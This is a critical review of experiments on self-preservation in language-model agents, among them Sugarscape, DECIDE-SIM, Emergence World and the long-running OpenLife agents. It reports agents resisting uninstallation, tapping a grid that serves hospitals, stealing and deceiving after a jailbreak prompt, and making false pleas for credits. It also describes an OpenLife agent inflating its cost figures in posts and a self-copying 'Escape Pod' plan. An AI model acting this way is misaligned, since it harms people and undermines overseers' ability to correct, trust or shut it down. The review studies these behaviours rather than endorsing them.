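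For any one model, a drop from six compliant trials out of six to two out of six gives a p-value of 0.06, because 30 of the 495 ways to choose the eight compliant trials from the twelve are as uneven as this. But unlike the game framing, the poison moved every model in the same direction or not at all. Three models refused four times each, and all twelve refusals were on the poisoned route. Across all eight models, the p-value is about 0.00015, so the poison and its warning clearly changed what the agents did.

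It is much less clear that the agents were choosing between their lives and their task. On the safe route, five models advanced exactly 14 cells in every run, so the treasure was presumably 14 cells away, and the paper places it in the same spot in both conditions. The agents that always complied on the poisoned route advanced only 6.7 cells on average. The likeliest reason is that the poison killed them about halfway. If so, nobody who entered the poison ever reached the treasure, and what Masumori and Ikegami call compliance was setting out on a walk that could not succeed. (Even that definition is uncertain. GPT-4o's two compliant runs can't both have covered seven cells unless some of its other runs went south, because its six runs add up to about eight.)

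An agent that cared only about the treasure would also have no reason to enter if it believed it would die on the way. Staying out therefore doesn't show whether an agent values its life or only its task. However, an agent might read "die soon" as leaving enough time to cross. A model might also take a warning from the person who set the task as a hint about what that person wants. A clearer test would let the agent collect the treasure before it died.

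This confusion between saving oneself and saving the task also arises with newer models. Zhang and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. The agent resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when its memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. The researchers attribute the incentive to resist to the agent's objective rather than to a survival instinct, since an agent that no longer runs can't pursue any goal.

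Masumori and Ikegami also counted hesitation steps, meaning sideways moves and other delays near the edge of the poison. GPT-4o averaged 11.0 such steps and GPT-4.1 only 1.2, and they connect hesitation with abandoning the task. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an exception, since it abandoned the task as often as GPT-4o did but averaged only 1.0 hesitation steps.

If avoiding the poison reflects self-preservation, it is a different trait from the one that leads to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its starving neighbour in half of the trials and walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away and mostly refused to enter the poison. Only GPT-4o put its own survival first in both experiments.

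### Later tests and newer models

All eight models are now out of date. In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues published results for 15 models, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, in scenarios where a person asks an agent to accept shutdown, replacement or restriction. The rate of self-preservation ranged from 4% of episodes for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because two models from the same company differ so much, the behaviour of Gemini 2.5 in a grid world is a poor guide to how its successors behave.

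In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested some of the original eight models on far more cases. They wrote 1,000 scenarios with the help of a language model, each offering a safe choice that might get the agent shut down and a harmful one that would preserve it. They asked each model for a public line of thought and a hidden one, with a choice in each. GPT-4.1, which had never attacked and had always walked into the poison in the Sugarscape test, made the harmful choice in 62.6% of its hidden answers and 4.0% of its public ones. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never made the harmful choice, but it also refused to answer about two thirds of the time. GPT-4.1's behavior differed so much between the two studies that a model's result on one of these tests doesn't tell us much about how it will do on another.

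The Claude models' peacefulness may not extend to every Claude model either. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 agents run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a small survival arena. Masumori and Ikegami did not test that model. The agents made between 61 and 85 attacks in each of the longer games at low and medium pressure. Attacks in this arena cause damage but don't always kill, and most settings were run only once.

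The closest study to a replication is by Moroni and colleagues, who did 135 runs with GPT-4o-mini. Their agents attacked in about 1.2% of the cases where they stood next to another agent, which they see as consistent with the earlier finding that the model never attacked. But the 1.2% is a rate per opportunity, while the earlier finding is a count over six trials. At that rate, an agent with a neighbour beside it for 20 turns would attack at least once about a fifth of the time, so six trials could easily include no attacks. Moroni and colleagues also found more attacks where sugar was scarce, roughly 4–5% of decisions compared with 2–3% where it was plentiful. This is some evidence that need increases aggression, even in a model that rarely attacks. They warn that their results may depend on the particular model, prompt, memory length and world.

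They also criticise Masumori and Ikegami for counting attacks without recording when an agent had the chance to make one. This criticism applies more to the crowded world, where agents wandered in and out of reach, than to the scarcity trials, where both agents started within reach of each other. Other work from 2026 uses Sugarscape to study different questions. *You Only Align Once* (2026), for instance, studies how cooperation spreads among 100 language-model agents. None of these studies repeats the two-agent trials or the poison task with more runs, although both are cheap to run.

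The original claim has become stronger as others cite it. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, list a survival instinct among the personality traits that can emerge in language models, although the number of attacks in their own game depended on whether the prompt included information about neighbours. Pasichnyk credits what appears to be the same experiment to other researchers and gives attack rates above 80% for both GPT-4o and Gemini, although only GPT-4o reached that level. Masumori and Ikegami's abstract makes that mistake easy, because it names three models and then gives the rate as over 80% "in the strongest models". Masumori and colleagues are more careful in their 2026 paper on OpenLife, where they write that resource pressure "can elicit self-preservative behavior" and that a disposition to self-maintenance "may nevertheless already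 be latent".

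## Other simulated worlds in which agents starve or are killed

A survival count combines drive, meaning that an agent acts to keep itself going, with competence, meaning that it can work out what it needs and get it in time. An agent that starves may lack either one. Even an agent that survives may only be good at a game whose rules it has read, just as a chess program protects its king without caring whether it loses.

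This hardly mattered in the two-agent Sugarscape trials, which had no food to manage, but it matters a great deal in five other simulated worlds from 2025 and 2026, where agents have to eat, earn or share to survive over a longer period.

### What ends an agent, and what its prompt tells it

In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) place a robot and two humans, all run by language models, in an isolated town with 15 units of food each. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) built DECIDE-SIM, where four copies of one model share a small battery and can also draw on a power grid that supplies hospitals and homes. In *The Energy Society*, agents earn energy by answering exam questions and use it up with every token they write. Agents in *TerraLingua* have a fixed lifespan as well as an energy store. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran a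 town with more than 40 locations, where ten agents choose among over 120 actions, including voting and arson.

| World | How an agent dies | What the prompt tells it | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival Games | Its health is zero at the end of a day | The full health rule, and that avoiding death is "always your top priority" | The robot's model, automatic feeding, prompts for and against wrongdoing |
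| DECIDE-SIM | Its power falls to zero | That its primary goal is to survive 13 rounds | The model, the starting power, messages about guilt and satisfaction |
| The Energy Society | Its energy falls to zero, but a donation revives it | The price of a token, the shutdown rule, and that it should stay active | Whose energy to maximise, token prices, memory, discussion, the supply of jobs, sabotage |
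| TerraLingua | Its energy falls to zero or its lifespan runs out | How much energy and time it has left | Among other things, how much food there is and where it lies |
| Emergence World | Its energy falls to zero, or the other agents vote to remove it | "YOU WILL DIE" at zero energy | The model |

By the definition used so far, the agents of The Energy Society are not mortal, because a neighbour can switch them back on.

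Four of the five prompts also give agents a reason to stay alive. In Emergence World, it is part of an "ultimate goal" that begins with living and exploring. Only TerraLingua gives its agents no set objective. An instruction to survive spoils a test for a survival instinct, because the model may simply be following the instruction. But it also makes a death more informative, because indifference is a less likely explanation when an agent was told to stay alive and had the means to do so.

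### Starving with food in the store

Most of Chen and colleagues' robots died this way. Each meal uses one unit of food and adds one point of fullness. An agent needs three points a day and loses a point of health overnight for each one it is missing. The robot in the printed prompt has 3 points of health, so one day without food would kill it, while 15 units would cover three meals a day for five days. Over three runs per model, the robots lived an average of 1.3 days with GPT-3.5-turbo, 2 days with GPT-4o and 3.3 days with DeepSeek-R1, the longest of the five models. They left between 8 and 12 units of food uneaten.

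One printed example of a robot's plan for the day suggests how this happened. In its 16 entries, the robot monitors the food supply, discusses "strategic resource management" with the humans, checks their health, cooks for its owner and eats only once, at five in the afternoon. With one meal, its health would drop from 3 to 1, and a second day like that would kill it. The prompt encourages this mistake by mentioning only dinner in its description of the robot's habits. It also requires the model to state clearly when the robot is eating, so a robot could go hungry because the model described a meal too vaguely.

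Chen and colleagues then had the program feed any agent that was about to starve and still had food. With that safeguard and the ordinary prompt, the robots lasted 6 or 7 days, and the program fed each one between 4 and 11 times, so a lack of food had not been the problem. With a further prompt designed to break the models' restraints, the GPT-4o robot's recorded offences rose from 0 to 244, mostly deception, spying and manipulation. The program still had to feed it 7 times, compared with 11 before, so a robot can evidently scheme for food and still fail to eat it.

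DeepSeek-R1 gives the best evidence against plain indifference. Chen and colleagues asked it to write ten first-day plans for a robot that had no food, while its owner had 10 units and its neighbour had 100. The plans contained 36 offences, 17 of them thefts, whereas R1's robots stole nothing in the ordinary runs. Having no food therefore changed the model's plans, but R1 also let its robots die when they still had 8 units.

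DECIDE-SIM has a less obvious version of the same failure. Under scarcity, each agent starts with 10 units of power, loses one per turn, and by the paper's reckoning needs 12.5 to last all 13 turns. The shared battery holds 10 more, so everyone survives if each agent draws 2.5. Agents run by Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never touched the forbidden grid, and only 45% of them survived. Mohammadi and Yavari publish an index of the power that each group collected, as a share of the 50 units that four agents need. The index shows where Haiku's power came from:

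```
power collected:    0.22 × 50 = 11
from the grid:      0.1 taps × 10 = 1
from the battery:   11 - 1 = 10
```

On average, then, these agents emptied the battery. They sought power they were allowed to use but divided it badly. Each agent may draw up to 5 units at once, so if two agents draw the maximum, nothing is left for the other two. Mohammadi and Yavari attribute the deaths to poor resource management and a lack of cooperation, and the draw limit supports this explanation.

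### Taking more than survival needs

Other models in DECIDE-SIM had the opposite problem. Each tap of the grid yields 10 units, and the prompt warns that it harms people who depend on that power. Under scarcity, the four agents run by Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped it 36 times per run. All four survived, and they collected more than seven times what they needed to do so. Taken alone, this looks like a strong drive to survive even by harming people.

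In one condition, which tests this reading, Mohammadi and Yavari gave each agent 30 units at the start, far more than it could use in 13 turns. They did ten runs per model in each condition.

| Model | Taps per run, ample power | Taps per run, scarce power | Survival when power was scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
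| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |

About two thirds of Gemini 2.0 Flash's tapping persisted when nobody needed the power, so only the remaining 11 or so taps can reflect scarcity. Scarcity made almost no difference for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3. A researcher who had run only the scarce condition would have attributed all the tapping to the threat of death.

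The surplus taps may not be greed either. In one printed log, a Gemini agent with 13 units writes that it needs more power to survive the next 11 turns. On turn 5 it has 16 units and calls this "dangerously low", although it loses one unit per turn and the run lasts only 13 turns. The agent may have overestimated the loss per turn, which the printed instructions don't state, or it may have miscalculated. Either mistake would make an agent hoard without making it value its life more.

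In another experiment, the program added a line to the agent's next prompt after each tap, saying that the agent felt strong guilt. When an agent shared, the program added a line about satisfaction instead. Gemini's taps under scarcity fell from 36.0 to 8.2 per run and every agent still survived, which confirms that little of the tapping was necessary.

### When thinking uses up energy

The Energy Society brings survival closer to the model's own operation, because the text that an agent generates is what drains its store. Each call costs

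```
energy = 0.015 × tokens × size^0.5
```

where size is in billions of parameters. Correct answers earn 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty, and wrong ones earn nothing. Three small models of about 4 billion parameters played alongside Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B for up to 30 rounds. The researchers tested six versions of the world under two objectives, with five runs of each, which makes 60 runs.

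When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the small models stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run of the standard version. Qwen3-8B lasted 14 rounds on average and earned 0.55 units for every unit it spent, while Qwen3.5-9B lasted only 5 rounds on average and earned 0.38.

In *The Energy Society*, when the surcharge for size was removed, no agent shut down under either objective, and both larger models earned more than they spent, though they still wrote more than the small models. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that larger models spend more than they earn even without the surcharge.

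The published energy figures allow an estimate, not made in the paper, of how many tokens each model wrote with and without the surcharge. Removing the surcharge cut the energy charged per token to a third for the largest model and to half for a model with 4 billion parameters. Dividing each model's energy use by its rate per token gives the estimate. When competing, Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 10,000 tokens per round at either rate, and Qwen3-8B about 7,700. The small models' output also barely changed. The prompt stated the rate, and at the higher rate the largest model was a few rounds from shutdown, but it did not write less.

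That could reflect a missing drive, or a habit from training that the model can't easily break, since developers train reasoning models to write at length before they answer. To test whether the models can write less, researchers could ask them to answer the same questions in half the tokens, with nothing at stake.

Memory also affects survival here, though it has no obvious connection to wanting to survive. Without a record of past rounds, competing agents chose hard questions 57% of the time instead of 38%, and one of the small models shut down in one run out of five, which never happened in the standard version.

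### Giving energy away

The cooperative version changed one sentence of the prompt to make the goal the total energy of all the agents. The agents then began donating, which they had never done when competing. Gemma4-E4B used 29% of its actions to donate, mostly to revive the two larger models, and shut down in two of five runs as a result. If this model had a drive to stay active, the new objective was enough to override it. A simpler explanation is that the models tried to raise whatever quantity the prompt specified.

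The agents also weren't good at supporting the group. No agent earned as much energy as it spent, and the larger models earned back less than half, so reviving them drained the group. These failures don't show that the agents didn't care about the group. The same caution should apply when an agent ordered to preserve itself does it badly.

TerraLingua's agents can also give energy to a neighbour or an offspring. The logs contain thefts and retaliation within the first few steps of a run and, much later, a message from an agent called ChildA: "I am reproducing to continue my legacy." Each offspring inherits its parent's personality traits with small mutations. These traits are part of the prompt, and the underlying language model does not change.

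When agents inherit traits, it is harder to tell whether a drive to survive comes from the language model. If a trait happens to make agents eat more often, those agents will live longer and leave more offspring, so the trait will spread. After many generations, selection for such inherited traits may produce a population that tries hard to survive, even though the model is no more inclined to survive than before.

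Useful knowledge can also build up outside the agents, because they can leave written objects on the grid that outlast them. In one case, an agent's path markers later helped others find their way and gather food. An agent that appears late and eats well may therefore owe its success to the notes it found.

### Ten agents in a town for fifteen days

An agent in Emergence World has to make several mistakes to starve. Its energy drains constantly, and it restores energy by going home and spending credits. Each agent starts with three credits. It can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant, or it can ask for credits or steal them. Akkil and colleagues ran five worlds with the same ten characters, roles and rules, for up to 15 days. The crime totals come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own page about the study.

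| Model running the agents | Alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, all dead in about four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10, all dead within seven days | 2 |
| A mixture of the four | 3 of 10 | 352 (237 in the paper) |

These figures come from one representative run of each world. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and found the same overall pattern, but the numbers varied. They used cheaper models rather than each company's best, and they warn against using the results to rank models.

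Press reports differ on whether agents died in the Gemini world. Akkil and colleagues count all ten alive at the end of the published run. The confusion may come from Mira, an agent that cast the deciding vote for its own removal. According to Emergence AI, Mira described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Every world had a character called Mira, and the one in the mixed world, where seven agents died, ran on Gemini.

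The crime totals are weak evidence about survival. Theft was the only one of these offences that brought in credits for energy, and it accounts for 24 of the 237 offences the paper lists for the mixed world. The prompt also listed punching and intimidation as ways to refill a separate need called influence, with a warning that violence is criminal. A punch could not kill by itself, because agents died only from lack of energy or by vote. Violence preceded the collapse of the Grok world, but the published figures don't establish that it was the cause.

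One of Grok's agents told the others that its energy was at zero, that it was dying and that it needed one credit. It held about 15 credits at the time, yet it never recharged. Its pleas suggest that it was desperate to live, which its failure to recharge seems to contradict. Claude's world was peaceful, but its agents made similar false appeals in 18 cases that Akkil and colleagues checked against the credit records.

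### Why did the GPT-5-mini agents starve?

Emergence AI says the agents died because they "failed to take actions related to survival", but this doesn't explain why they failed to act. The prompt had warned them in capital letters. Perhaps the warning had no effect on what this model tried to do, or perhaps the model couldn't keep track of a routine that involved credits, grants, travel and recharging over several days.

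Other measurements from the same run show that the GPT-5-mini agents neglected nearly everything, whereas an agent that lacked only a survival drive would neglect its energy and otherwise behave normally. They cast no votes, although proposals were waiting. Only 23.5% of the buildings were visited by three or more of the ten agents, and only 21.4% of the standard tools were used by that many. The Grok agents died sooner, yet their figures were 64.7% and 56.4%, so early death doesn't explain why the GPT-5-mini agents did so little.

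This is evidence against the idea that the model specifically lacked a survival drive. It doesn't show that the model lacked ability, because an agent with little initiative of any kind would have behaved the same way.

The survivors are no easier to interpret. Claude's agents also passed laws, published 193 blog posts and voted regularly, so they were good at the town's activities in general. They may also have stayed alive because the prompt made that part of their ultimate goal, just as they followed the rules against crime. But Gemini's agents lived just as long while breaking the rules against violence and arson throughout. Obedience therefore can't fully explain survival in this town, though general skill still could.

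### Comparisons that separate drive from competence

The easiest useful test would replace Chen and colleagues' automatic feeding with an offer. Each evening, the program would tell the robot that it will die overnight unless it eats, and ask whether it wants a meal from its own store. If the robot accepts, it had probably been failing to plan, whereas declining with nothing to gain would be much better evidence that it lacks a drive to survive. Automatic feeding can't reveal this because the robot has no choice. However, the offer also strongly hints at the right answer, so accepting it wouldn't prove that the drive was the model's own.

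A fuller test would give the agent a second thing to keep alive. Suppose the forager also tends a plant that dries out as fast as the forager loses energy, and that watering the plant takes as many trips as feeding itself. If the plant thrives and the forager starves, the forager was able to keep something alive but didn't do so for itself. If both die, the task was probably too hard. If both live, the forager can keep both levels above zero but may not treat its own as special. The experimenter could then make supplies too short for both and see which one the forager saves. The prompt would have to describe the two needs in equally strong terms, because in Masumori and Ikegami's study, adding one sentence about a game sharply reduced GPT-4o's attacks.

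It also helps to vary an agent's need while keeping the task the same, as Mohammadi and Yavari did with starting power. Need already varies this way in TerraLingua, because no action can lengthen an agent's lifespan. An agent with three steps left and plenty of energy gains no extra life by eating. If it keeps collecting food for itself at the same rate, it is acting out of habit or treating energy as a score. If it stops, or spends the energy on offspring, its behaviour at least depends on how much life it has left. The TerraLingua data are public, so researchers could check this without running a new simulation.

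## Six agents living on a budget on the open internet

The designers of TerraLingua and the other simulated worlds decided how much food there would be and how an agent could get it. Masumori and colleagues gave up that control in OpenLife, which they described in June 2026 after running it for about twelve weeks. Its six agents live on the internet, where they can browse, write code, publish and use payment services. Each began with $600 to pay for its own model calls, and nobody knew beforehand whether an agent could earn a living there.

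The agents sami and uro ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and "me" on GPT-5.4. The sixth, nyx, ran on Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model on a local machine. The agents posted about 10,500 messages on Discord, a chat service, where they talked to one another and to the researchers. Their session transcripts hold about 70,000 turns.

The agent sami also publishes posts, under the names "sami openlife" and "samiopenlife", that add detail about what it had read and what people had told it. The posts are much less reliable on numbers. After 58 days, posting as samiopenlife, it put its running costs at $15 a day (*What $15 a Day Buys You*). Three weeks later, it put them at $30 a day (*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*). By the researchers' figures, an agent that used up its $600 and every later allowance would have spent about $1,140 by mid-June, less than half of the $2,370 sami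 claimed.

### How an agent wakes, acts and pays

OpenLife is built on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent. The model starts with no memory of earlier sessions, so it first reads a set of files. In *How I Rebuild My Identity Every 2 Hours* (2026), sami openlife listed these as a description of who it is (SOUL.md), long-term notes, the diary for that day and the day before, the remaining budget and a plan of action, totaling perhaps 10,000 tokens. The default SOUL.md described an excellent assistant, and sami had replaced it with its own text by its third day.

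After reading, the agent acts, for example by writing an essay, answering a message or repairing a server. Before the session ends, it leaves notes for the next session. In *What It's Like to Read Your Own Handoff* (2026), samiopenlife described one of sami's notes from August, which contained finished and unfinished work, server addresses, recent contacts and a ranked list of what to do next.

Other processes run alongside these sessions. One gathers information from outside. Another maintains a memory graph, a network of linked memories, and changes the links according to what the memories mean rather than how often they come up. A model also evaluates experiences in words, instead of giving the numerical reward that a reinforcement learner would receive. Another process suggests changes to an agent's self-description. In samiopenlife's *Convergence Without Communication*, liv accepts some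 of these suggestions, rejects others and sends some back.

Every call to a model reduces the budget, which Masumori and colleagues call the agent's metabolism. Just waking up is expensive because the model has to reread all those files. On its fourth day, sami reported 14 wakings at $0.73 each, or $10.22, about half of what it could spend in a day. The cost also tends to rise with age, as the diary and notes get longer.

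### Earn your living or die

The agent sami openlife writes in *$600 to Live* (2026) that its first instruction was "Live freely". On the third day, its creator told it that it had $600 for thirty days, after which the instruction was to "earn your own living or die". The agent read its balance each time it woke. *My Memory Architecture* reports that it had $428 left by day 9, listed under a heading about how much life remained.

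An agent whose only goal was survival could simply have slept. At $0.73 per waking, $600 would pay for more than two years of waking once a day and doing nothing else. Like the models in The Energy Society, this agent did not economise, and it spent about $19 a day over those nine days.

This is weak evidence of indifference to death, though. Masumori and colleagues let the balance run until it was empty, but sami had heard "thirty days" and may have taken that as a deadline it couldn't extend by saving money. It may also have had little control over its sleep. During its first nights the heartbeat woke it every five minutes, and it spent $0.85 of its daily budget, then $1, writing more than 40 times that it was going back to sleep. Its creator then told it to set its own alarms, but by day 6 it had failed to do so more than 50 times.

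When the agents did try to extend their lives, they tried to earn money, but none made enough to keep running after the $600 was spent. Masumori and colleagues say this was because the system was not yet good at sustained work that nobody had assigned, and because an agent has few ways to be paid on the internet. Websites require phone numbers and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out. Two publishing platforms closed sami's accounts, a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids, and another produced no jobs. Someone called the agents' mass posting "slop", and readers mostly ignored it.

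The same openness exposed them to fraud. The agent liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent the email. No disaster followed, and the agents began recording how much they trusted each contact. They also moved from posting in bulk to writing things only they could write, on platforms that suited them better.

As with the robots that starved with food in the store, failing to earn doesn't necessarily mean an agent lacks drive. A lack of opportunity is a much more plausible cause on the internet than it was in the simulated worlds. Masumori and colleagues also observe that a model that competently solves problems it is given as tasks is markedly worse at finding the problems it must solve to keep itself going.

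### The income that removed the threat

From 9 May, the researchers gave each agent $15 a day. An agent that ran out of money stopped only until the next allowance arrived at 7 a.m. Tokyo time, so for roughly the second half of the twelve weeks the agents were not mortal in the sense used here.

In the first half, the agents were told that they would die if they ran out of money, but the researchers never had to carry out this threat. Those weeks are still evidence of how a model behaves when it has reason to believe that its survival depends on its money. They don't show what an agent would do at the end if no one rescued it, because the researchers stepped in before that point.

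The agent sami kept talking about death after the danger had passed. In its post from day 79, it asked readers for money and warned that without a new budget there would be "no next session", though three weeks earlier it had explained that its budget refilled every morning. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes other agents that begged strangers for $20 and said they would otherwise be shut down.

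The first success came in mid-June, when a stranger paid $5 for *Living AI: 20 Essays*, a short book the agent had compiled from its own essays. The agent found out about a day later, when it checked the sales figures. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income that an agent earned on its own, outside any task they had assigned. In its posts, sami also mentions $50 for building a bot in its second week. Five dollars is a third of one day's allowance, or enough for about seven wakings at the price sami gave in March.

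Sales continued after the paper. In *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells* (2026), samiopenlife counted eleven sales totalling $55 from June to mid-August, about 6% of its allowance over the same two months. One buyer had bought each of the first three volumes as it appeared, and others bought several at once, so the sales came from fewer than eleven people, although the post treats them as eleven people's separate decisions. According to the post, Masumori set up the files, payments and shop page for the fourth volume because the agent could not do this within a session.

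### Why self-started activity rose

Masumori and colleagues counted an agent's Discord message as a reaction if a human or another agent had posted within the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. At first almost all were reactions, but spontaneous messages later rose steeply and eventually made up most of the messages.

The steep rise followed a change to the agents' instructions in late April. OpenClaw's default prompt called the agent a "personal assistant" with no goals of its own and instructed it not to "pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". It also instructed the agent to stay silent when it had nothing to do. The researchers removed all of this and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". They also changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts the agents read.

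Masumori and colleagues accept that this plausibly drove much of the rise and that they cannot separate its effect from emergence. The case for this simpler explanation is stronger than they suggest. Deleting an instruction to keep quiet when idle should produce more unprompted messages whether or not the agent has acquired any interest of its own. The labels could have a similar effect, because developers train models to play an assistant that waits for a user's request.

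The researchers made the change because the agents rarely started anything on their own. Spontaneous activity then increased, as intended. This is an engineering success, but it would be odd to count the increase as something the agents developed by themselves.

The period before the change was not a clean baseline either. Within three days of starting, while its prompt still contained the standing instruction against self-preservation, sami had been told to live freely and to earn its living or die, and its folders included a "survival plan" for making money. So sami had already begun to pursue survival to some extent before the late-April edit, which resolved a conflict between two sets of instructions.

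After 9 May the number of messages fell, but the spontaneous share stayed high. If fear of running out of money had driven the agents to act, removing that danger should have reduced the share, so this looks like evidence that fear had not been driving them.

Unfortunately, the 15-minute rule makes the share hard to interpret when the volume changes. The agents averaged about five messages an hour over the whole run. Suppose messages arrive at random moments:

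```
share after 15 quiet minutes = exp(-rate per hour × 0.25)
5 messages an hour:    exp(-1.25)  = 29%
2.5 messages an hour:  exp(-0.625) = 54%
```

Halving the traffic would nearly double the share of "spontaneous" messages even if what prompts an agent to write didn't change. Real conversations come in bursts, so these percentages are only illustrative, but a quieter channel will still raise the share. This effect can't easily explain the rise in late April, when the agents were becoming more active. The deleted instructions explain that rise better.

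The rule can also misclassify a delayed reply as a spontaneous message. For example, if an agent sleeps for half an hour and then answers an old question, the rule counts that answer as spontaneous.

### Six agents that came to write differently

To find out whether the agents became individuals, Masumori and colleagues looked at what they wrote when no message had prompted them. A program converted each text into a list of 768 numbers so that texts with similar content lay close together. They then calculated a silhouette score, which for a single text is

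```
score = (b - a) / max(a, b)
```

Here a is the average distance from a text to the same agent's other texts, and b is the average distance to the texts of the nearest other agent. A text with a = 0.4 and b = 0.5 scores 0.2. A score near zero means a reader could not tell from the content which agent wrote the text.

The average was close to zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level through June. The researchers controlled the sample size for each six-day period, so the drop in output after the allowance began cannot have produced the trend. In Discord conversation, the score stayed near zero throughout.

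The agents' files account for this pattern better than their models do, although the models came from different companies and have different styles. Differences between the models should have been visible from the beginning, and in conversation too. The agent uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, liv turned artificial-life models into animations made of text characters, and sami wrote essays about memory. An agent that rereads notes about music every time it wakes will go on writing about music, while in a shared chat everyone writes about the same subject.

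Masumori and colleagues describe the result as a difference in concerns and behaviour, not a stable personality. The measurement does establish that agents left to themselves diverged in what they worked on, most of which nobody had assigned. But it would give a similar result for one model given six different diaries. The agents sami and uro share a model, so researchers could exchange their files to help find out where the differences come from. If each agent then took up the other's interests, the individuality would lie in the text.

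Masumori and colleagues also counted mentions and replies, and found that the agents settled into different positions in the group. Sami received the most, liv sent the most, and nyx stayed at the edge. With one agent in each position, the counts can't show whether nyx was peripheral because of its history or because it ran on the smallest model.

### Signed records of a continuing life

The agents wanted to know whether an account that claimed to be an autonomous agent was one, or whether a person was prompting a model by hand and posting the results. The agent sami proposed a "proof of life", which the others adopted. It required an agent to pass an authentication check without help, show a continuous record of running on its own budget, and obtain signatures from established agents that recognised it as the same peer as before.

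The signatures rely on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the code. By signing the hash of sami's memory, liv records that this exact memory existed and vouches for it. In its March post on memory, sami had described the risk that someone could edit its files while it slept and the next session would accept the edits as real memories. A signed hash would expose such an edit if the agent compared the files with the last signed version before trusting them.

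The scheme proves less about identity than its name suggests. Two copies of the same files have the same hash, and sami had noted that both copies would believe they were sami. A signature records that peers were convinced, but it can't rule out a human operator, because a person could run the files, write the next entry and ask for a new signature. The budget requirement meant much less after 9 May, because a continuous record then showed that the researchers had kept paying.

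A companion plan, the Escape Pod protocol, would let an encrypted copy of an agent move to another machine once the group agreed that the agent's host had died. The plan provides for self-preservation and copying, which is close to what the deleted instruction had forbidden. Masumori and colleagues report that they have not seen the agents seek harmful escalation, seize resources or try to get around their containment. They don't offer this as a guarantee of safety, because people control the money, watch the agents and can stop any of them.

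The scheme does show that language models given a long-running situation will design institutions that suit it. It is harder to say whether they did so because continuity mattered to them, since they could have drawn on the many examples of passports, witnesses and wills in human writing, and they knew what kind of project they were in.

### Subjects who had read about the study

Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not naive. The agents could find the project's descriptions of them online, and the idea that they were artificial life occasionally came up in their activity. In a post on the third day, sami gave its official birthday as 8 August 1987, supposedly the date of the first conference on artificial life (which was actually in September). The post appeared about a month before the researchers changed the prompt to say that the agents were artificial life.

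In June, samiopenlife wrote in *Why I Submitted a Paper to a Conference* (2026) that it was the experiment its own paper described. A follow-up paper, "Self-Reports from Open-world Artificial Life", presents six agents' answers to a structured survey, and sami is both an author and a subject. In *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me* (2026), sami writes that the data stop on 14 July, when it had written 295 essays, and that the paper was due at the ALIFE conference on 20 August.

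In one of the more striking survey answers, sami described its notes as "a letter I wrote to a stranger". By then the agent had been publishing and selling essays on that theme for months, and it read its own earlier versions each time it woke. The survey is a good record of what such an agent says about itself after that history, but it doesn't show what the agent would have said without it.

### Building as a way of finding out

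The researchers kept changing the agents' design and instructions. They merged sessions, reworked the information given to the model, and added processes for monitoring the agent's own thinking and for noticing what its surroundings allowed it to do. They mark the main changes with dashed lines in their figures, and warn there that the lines show only when changes happened and don't establish cause.

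They defend all this as a "constructive" inquiry in the tradition of artificial life, in which one builds a system that tries to persist, learns from its difficulties what it lacks, and then adds it. They call the repairs and the human help "not lapses in experimental hygiene but constituents of the method", because a system frozen for measurement could not develop ways of maintaining itself or reshape its surroundings.

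*Artificial Life in the Wild* (2026), the call for an ALIFE 2026 workshop on artificial life outside the laboratory, asked for methods from ecology and field biology and for reports of failures that appear only after week six. OpenLife reports several failures that a short simulation would have missed, including the rising cost of rereading a growing history and the loss of one source of income after another.

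The defence works for claims about possibilities and obstacles. One working example is enough to show that six agents can run for months, keep usable records across thousands of interruptions and sell a book. A failed attempt can reveal an unforeseen obstacle, and a repair that gets the system past it is some evidence that the obstacle was real.

The record can't support claims about why the agents behaved as they did. When self-started activity rises after the researchers delete a prohibition, rename the speakers and merge sessions, the record doesn't show how much each change contributed, let alone how much came from the agents' own tendencies. More weeks of observation would not help, because the old system is no longer there for comparison.

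The constructive method can sometimes avoid that loss. Among the six agents, sami and uro shared a model, as did liv and ne. The researchers could have changed the instructions for one agent in each pair and waited two weeks before changing them for the other. Both would have ended up with the same repairs, and comparing them during those two weeks would have shown how much of the new activity came from the new instructions.

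## Language models in physical bodies

OpenLife's agents could run out of money, but they had no physical bodies that could be damaged or wear out. A robot can break in a fall, and its battery drains even if nobody has written a rule about energy. This answers one objection to the forager, that its needs existed only because a programmer had written them in. The robot's language model still receives information about its body only through readings and pictures from other software.

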